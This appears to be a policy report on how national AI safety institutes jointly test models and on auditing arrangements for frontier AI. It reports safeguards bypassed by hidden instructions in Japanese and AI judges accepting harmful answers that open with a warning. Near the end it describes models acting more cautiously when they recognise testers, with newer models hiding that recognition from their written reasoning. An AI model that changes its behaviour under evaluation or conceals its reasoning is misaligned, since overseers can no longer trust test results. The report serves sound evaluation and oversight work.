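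The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent time refining its instructions, and the model got an F1 score of 82.7%. The British and Singaporean teams gave it only basic instructions, and it got 73.3% and 77.5% respectively. All three scores may be sound, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with carefully refined instructions, while the British one is closer to what a user would get with little effort.

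### Do safeguards work in other languages?

The February 2025 exercise tested whether models that handle harmful requests safely in English also do so in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore then ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages.

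On average, people who knew the languages judged about 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English, but some gaps were much larger. In Japan's own tests, hidden or conflicting instructions got past one model's safeguards 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English.

The institutes also had another AI model mark the answers. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15% of Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages.

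A modest rate of disagreement can badly distort a result when the errors all go the same way. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human markers found 81 unacceptable. The AI judge caught 41 of those, missed the other 40, and never rejected an answer that people had accepted. A country that relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. Across the exercise, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful details.

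Translation caused other differences. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. The Telugu testers worked from English translations of Japanese prompts, so any mistake in the first translation carried over into the second.

Some differences would remain even with perfect translation. One prompt concerned the copyright of *The Waste Land*, but Canada's testers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's work had been out of copyright there since 2016. Supplying the poem could therefore be illegal in one country and legal in another. French and English markers also disagreed about whether similar answers were detailed enough to help a wrongdoer.

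### Why agents are harder to compare

The third exercise tested agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results from nine members, not including the United States. Testers gave two models 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.

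On average, one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. With 156 tasks and a single run, the margin of error for the better model in one language is about 8 points, before allowing for mistakes in marking. Many of the gaps between languages could therefore be due to chance. The two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

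Translators had to handle about 1,000 simulated tools as well as the tasks. If they changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's data, the agent might search for someone who did not exist. For some harmless tasks, the marking rules failed a model that did not use the tools, so a translation error could make a model look less safe.

Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the hacking part, which used two open-weight models and 119 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Changing the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, and raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. In the UK institute's 2026 tests, newer models gained far more from a higher limit.

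### What happened when two institutes built the same test separately

The best evidence on whether agent tests agree comes from Singapore and South Korea. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office and household tasks in which an agent could accidentally leak private information. In one, the agent had to send outside partners a meeting summary without revealing that the company was thinking of suing them.

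Each institute designed six of the tasks, and both tested all 12. They used the same three models, marking criteria and AI judge, but built their testing software separately. Each ran every task ten times per model. The table shows how often a model did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
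| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| South Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| South Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two results are within 5 points of each other, which is encouraging for software that two teams wrote independently. Some of the remaining difference on the Korean tasks comes from Singapore's scoring rule, which left out 17 runs that hit a limit before they finished. If Singapore had counted them as failures, its result for each model would have been within one run in 60 of South Korea's.

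The gap for model B on Singapore's tasks is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large in a given comparison only about one time in 100. The institutes agreed almost exactly on safety, since the model leaked nothing in all 60 runs in Singapore and in 59 of 60 in South Korea. But they disagreed about how often it finished the job correctly. On that measure, model B was the best of the three models in Singapore and the worst in South Korea.

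The two set-ups differed in several ways that could have caused this. South Korea connected agents to some live services, while Singapore used local copies. They also set different limits on how long an agent could continue. In Singapore's set-up, an AI model playing the user took turns talking with the agent, but in South Korea's, the agent had to choose to call a tool to ask the user a question. An agent that rarely asked would have missed details it needed.

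### When can one country rely on another's results?

Test results are more useful abroad for ranking models than for deciding whether a model meets a fixed threshold. If both countries allowed government offices to buy only agents that fully succeeded in at least half of Singapore's tasks, model B would pass in Singapore and fail in South Korea. But model B ranked first in both countries on this combined measure.

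NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that members completed in Seoul, recommends that testers always mark answers in the same way, but lets them vary the prompts when they want to find the most a model can do. This is sensible because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. But two teams may then put different amounts of effort into their prompts, as the American and British teams did with the reading test.

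The guidance mainly covers question-and-answer tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and trials of uplift, which provide most of the evidence that governments want about hacking and biological weapons. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so members could follow all of it and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

A government that wants to use a foreign result should ask for the records of the test runs as well as the score. It could then re-mark a sample, check for broken tools, and rerun a few harmless tasks to see whether its own set-up gives similar answers. These checks would have quickly exposed Singapore's early maths problem.

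Some members may not be able to run the joint tests themselves. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the joint exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the marking rules. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's testers could spot the mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the marking. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

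Adan and colleagues propose that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a joint test. This would slow the tests down, and some institutes would need more computing power. But an institute that only translates and marks other people's tests cannot independently check the results.

### Britain's G20 plan

Britain wants to take international cooperation beyond testing methods. It will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out four aims:

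- People can control AI, and can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK institute is due to publish details of proposed new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own.

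The G20 has a clear advantage over the network because it includes China and India. Its drawback is that Singapore and Kenya are not members, and Singapore has helped lead every joint exercise. Britain could invite both countries as guests.

The timetable is slow for a fast-moving subject. Burnham hopes for a deal during 2027 but conceded that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November, The Straits Times reported. G20 agreements depend on consensus and are not legally binding. Governments could easily sign a promise to let "independent experts" check developers if each country could decide who counted as independent and what the experts could see.

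In September 2026, the United States and China announced a separate AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Axios. After a second meeting in November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An incident channel could be useful even without shared tests, since one government can warn another about an out-of-control AI agent without explaining how it evaluates models.

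### Will national security keep the serious tests apart?

Governments will probably share only their less sensitive tests. Hacking and biological tests can contain dangerous secrets, and an intelligence agency may want to use a software flaw itself instead of telling an ally about it. Governments also compete, and NIST has said that the US centre will promote American interests in the network. In autumn 2026 the White House asked companies to temporarily keep new models from British testers.

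The network's record fits this view. Its three joint exercises mostly used public tests and open-weight models. Britain and the United States have done more sensitive work together, including tests of unreleased models, but they did it bilaterally, as close allies.

Sharing work helps institutes catch mistakes that even experienced teams miss on their own. Singapore's software marked correct maths answers as wrong until the other teams compared their records. Testers who speak only English would have missed the weak safeguards in Japanese.

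Governments can get some of this benefit without revealing their tasks. Two countries could each run their own secret hacking tests on the same model, then exchange only the scores and margins of error. They would also both run a small set of shared, harmless tasks to check that their equipment and settings gave similar results. If their scores matched on the shared tasks but not on the secret ones, the difference probably lay in the secret tests, and they could decide how much more to tell each other.

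Open-weight models are the best place to begin joint testing, because no company or foreign ministry can block the tests and criminals in every country can use the same models. China might be more willing to join tests of these models than of unreleased ones, but Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government might not welcome the results.

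## Could outside auditors or new laws make up for what the institutes lack?

Outside auditors could supply more people with regular access inside AI companies, and a new law could protect a testing body from political control. Neither would make the tests more reliable. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but each will choose its own auditor and write the standards for its own controls. The bill that has advanced furthest in Congress would give the US centre a legal basis, but it would not make the centre's director hard to dismiss or require the centre to publish.

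| Proposal | Main gap it would fill | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors hired by AI companies | Too little regular checking inside companies | The companies |
| Federally funded research centres | The NSA both sets and applies the threshold for covered models | The US government |
| Accredited private testing firms | Too few testers | The firms' customers, with some public start-up money |
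| A testing body set up by law | Political control and insecure funding | Taxpayers, or AI companies through a levy |

### Auditors that the companies hire

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checking that each company promised to set up:

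1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and in use.
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. In November, ABC News reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

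Officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Each company has until the end of the year to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its controls. It must have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to hold a board review by the same date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that hired an auditor on 30 December would meet the deadline for hiring one even if it received no report in 2027.

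It is also unclear what the auditors will check the companies against. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's text, under which auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's policy is that staff will read every alert about an AI agent's behaviour within 24 hours. An auditor samples 200 alerts, finds that staff read them all in time and reports that the control works. But GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against the UK institute's simulated company network took five hours, so an agent could do its damage long before anyone read the alert.

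An auditor with a common standard could say that 24 hours was too slow. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may eventually write a common one. For now, each company has its own standards, which are due a month after it hires the auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would benefit from stricter rules on who may do the work, but she is right that the accord leaves these questions open.

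### What happened in finance

Companies have long paid their own financial auditors, with mixed results. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while selling it consulting services, and Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can punish them. Even so, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditing turned into "rubber stamping" before the 2008 financial crisis.

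Investors rely on audited accounts. But financial auditors work with shared accounting rules, inspectors who check their work and penalties for bad audits, and the accord provides none of these.

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. The client can also shop around. Imagine that a model has a serious fault and that any competent auditor would have a 30% chance of missing it. If a regulator assigns one auditor, the chance of a clean report is 30%. If the company can try three auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publish only the report it likes best, the chance of at least one clean report is

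1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

None of the three auditors has to be dishonest for this to happen.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several protections, including standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit modelled on the accounting board. The government would approve its standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

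Someone other than the audited company could pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, large business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. Insurers are an attractive choice because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they would have less reason to pay for audits of catastrophic risks that their policies exclude. There is little evidence about how well any of these arrangements would work, and Brundage and colleagues recommend more research instead of choosing one.

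### Are there enough independent auditors?

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the six signatory companies. Anthropic already hosts six METR staff. If each company hosted a team that size, at the $250,000 per person a year assumed earlier for the US centre, the total cost would be $9 million a year.

Finding the 36 people would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has between 21 and 50 staff and that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. If AI companies quickly hire many more auditors, some may come from the UK institute and the US centre.

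The field is also small enough that auditors and AI company staff often know each other. Gyges argues that METR employees who deal with Anthropic would probably fail the independence test for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated someone they were auditing. Working inside the company could make this worse. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, calls it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in an article by Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

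But an auditor who keeps their distance may miss a lot. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. A company could rotate its embedded auditors every year, giving them time to learn how the company works but less time to make friends. Rotation would also require more auditors, the resource in shortest supply.

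*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators also face political attacks over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Such ties might make an evaluator too worried about AI, while friendships at Anthropic might make the same person too lenient. Disclosing both would help readers judge the evaluator's report.

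Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice in AI. At the next level, auditors see more private information, examine the whole company and rely less on what it tells them. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. The accord's first auditors will therefore have to trust some of what companies tell them.

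### Research centres between the developers and the NSA

The proposal from the Federation of American Scientists deals with a narrower problem, the NSA director's power both to set the threshold in the classified US programme and to apply it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit organisations that do long-term research for a government sponsor, and Liu names four:

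- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

A developer would share its model, a centre would assess it, and agency officials would make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services before agencies use them.

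The centres have two big advantages over auditors hired by AI companies. They do not depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings, technical staff and Defense Department contracts. A team of ten at $250,000 each would cost about $2.5 million a year, plus computing. Developers may care more about the extra time than the cost, because the government can hold a model for up to 30 days and a second assessment would have to fit into that period or extend it.

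The centres are independent of the companies but not of the government. The Defense Department would appoint them, and the NSA, which is part of that department, sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list. A centre that relies on the department for its budget might hesitate to report that the NSA had misjudged a model. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the job to a centre with a different sponsor, such as one of the Energy Department's laboratories, and having it send a copy of each assessment to the intelligence committees.

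Even then, the public would learn little, and the programme would still not cover models that are dangerous in other ways. The proposal is a good way to fix one part of the American system, but it would not replace the public testing that the White House restricted in June.

### A market of accredited testing firms in Britain

Britain's government wants private firms to do more of the checking. Its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance (testing and auditing that gives customers reason to trust a system) includes plans to make the field more professional and an £11 million fund for new methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose adding the scheme mentioned earlier, in which the UK institute helps set requirements for testing firms and UKAS, the national accreditation service, certifies those that meet them.

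A water company that wants to use an AI agent to control its pumps could choose a testing firm from the UKAS list and ask it to attack the agent, check the alarms and report the results. The institute would not have to test every AI system that a water company, hospital or bank wants to buy, so its staff could concentrate on frontier models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also expect economic benefits. AI assurance already adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy, and the government estimates that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. That forecast seems optimistic because it implies very fast growth in a field that still lacks agreed tests. It also gives ministers a reason to want many firms certified quickly, even if strict requirements would exclude most of them.

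The public cost would be small at first, since the £11 million fund is less than a fifth of the institute's average yearly budget. But setting requirements would take time from the institute's specialists, and ministers would have to widen its remit.

Experience with other products suggests that such a market can grow. Independent laboratories test products from toys to electronics, and one of them, UL, has its safety mark on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. They add that governments have often had to require testing before every manufacturer took part. An accredited firm would also have the same access problem as the institute, because it has no right to see an unreleased model.

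UKAS can check a firm's competence only if there is an agreed way of doing the work. Such agreement is realistic for some tests of the water company's agent, such as whether the alarms go off and whether staff can shut the agent down. If a firm tested the claim that a frontier model would never deceive its developer, UKAS could confirm that the firm kept good records and had no conflict of interest, but not that its test could detect deception. The institute should therefore write requirements first for the kinds of test that already work, and say openly which claims no certified firm can verify.

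Private firms are already trying to keep certificates from going out of date. Desai describes a joint service from an American accountants' association and AIUC, an AI insurance start-up. It combines an ordinary examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Testing every quarter is clearly better than a single audit, but models can change between tests. Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026.

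### A testing body set up by law

Private auditors would do little to stop ministers from changing an institute's remit or keeping its results secret. A law could set up a body with a clear remit and several years of funding. It could give the director a fixed term of, say, six years and allow dismissal only for misconduct. To stop ministers from hiding results they disagree with, the law could also require the body to publish a summary of every test within three months of a model's release, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

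Legal status need not cost much in itself. The main expense would be staff and computing, and the 2026 proposals for the US centre ranged from $10 million to $100 million a year. If Congress raised the larger amount through a levy, the six companies that signed the accord would pay less than $17 million each. Company fees already fund the accounting board that Congress created after Enron. With a levy, the testing body would not depend on the yearly budget, and the companies would have no say in who tested them.

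None of the bills described earlier goes this far. Even the AI Security and Innovation Act includes no fixed term for the director and no duty to publish. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls another proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, "a meaningful step forward". But he argues that oversight begins too late unless companies record events as they happen and someone truly independent checks the records. A company that writes its account after an incident can leave out the warnings it ignored.

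Neither British bill described earlier would set up such a body, and the government has not yet kept its 2024 promise to put the institute at arm's length from ministers.

A fixed term also gives limited protection, at least in the United States, where President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies in 2025 before their terms had ended. A British government with a majority could repeal the law, though it would have to do so in public.

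The law could also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues give the example of rules that apply only to models whose initial training used more than a certain amount of computing. Developers now get much of their improvement from later training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, so a dangerous model could fall below the limit. Lawmakers could avoid this by defining the body's job in the law and letting the body update the technical limits.

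The hardest problem is that a duty to publish results gives companies more reason to refuse voluntary tests they expect to do badly on. A law that guarantees publication would therefore also have to guarantee testers access to at least the most capable models.

### What could AI testing copy from cars and aircraft?

Other industries have had decades to decide who should test products, set standards and enforce them. The table compares two such industries with frontier AI in the United States.

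| | Cars | Aircraft | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard? | The federal road safety agency | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nobody at federal level; NIST's guidance is voluntary |
| Who tests? | Manufacturers and the agency | Manufacturers, under FAA supervision | Developers, and outsiders by agreement |
| Who can act on a bad result? | The agency can order a recall | The FAA can refuse approval or ground aircraft | The testing bodies can only warn |

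Few people object to the road safety agency doing all three jobs. It publishes its crash results, and carmakers can repeat the tests. American insurers also fund a separate institute that crash-tests cars and publishes its own ratings. This partly supports the idea that insurers could pay for AI audits, although car insurers can estimate what safety is worth from data on millions of accidents.

Aviation is generally very safe, but it offers a warning about letting companies certify their own products. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Over the years the FAA had let manufacturers take over more of its work, until Boeing certified 96% of the parts for the 737 MAX. In internal surveys cited by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests reported undue pressure from managers, and 29% feared the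 consequences of raising safety concerns. Congress limited such self-certification in 2020.

Like those Boeing employees, the internal teams in the White House accord have to report problems to the company that pays them. The outside auditor is meant to catch what they miss. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the crashes that auditors should be genuinely independent, but that independence is not enough. An outsider who does not understand the technology can only approve what the company's engineers have decided, and government agencies struggle to match the salaries of people who do.

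The comparison breaks down over measurement. When a car of mass m hits a wall at speed v, its structure has to absorb energy of

E = ½mv²

A 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 56 kilometres per hour has about 180 kilojoules of kinetic energy. Increasing the speed by 10% increases the energy by 21%, whatever the make of car. Engineers also know fairly well which forces break a rib or a skull, and they can check their tests against real accidents.

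There is no such formula for the danger of an AI model. Doubling the number of tokens in a test may change nothing, or may let the model finish an attack it would otherwise have abandoned. There are also no records of thousands of AI catastrophes to show which test scores came before them.

A car also does not usually behave differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars were an exception, because engineers had programmed their software to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers discovered this by measuring emissions on the road. An AI model can start to behave differently under test without anyone having planned it. The non-profit laboratory Transluce reported in August 2026 that models gave somewhat more cautious answers when they identified the user as an employee of an AI company. The average effect was small,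 but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person.

Lawmakers could therefore divide up the work as other industries do, with public results, testers independent of the manufacturer and an agency that can order a recall. The testing body would need the power to replace its tests as soon as it found that a dangerous model could pass them, so the law could not set a permanent pass mark of the kind it might set for the strength of a seat belt.
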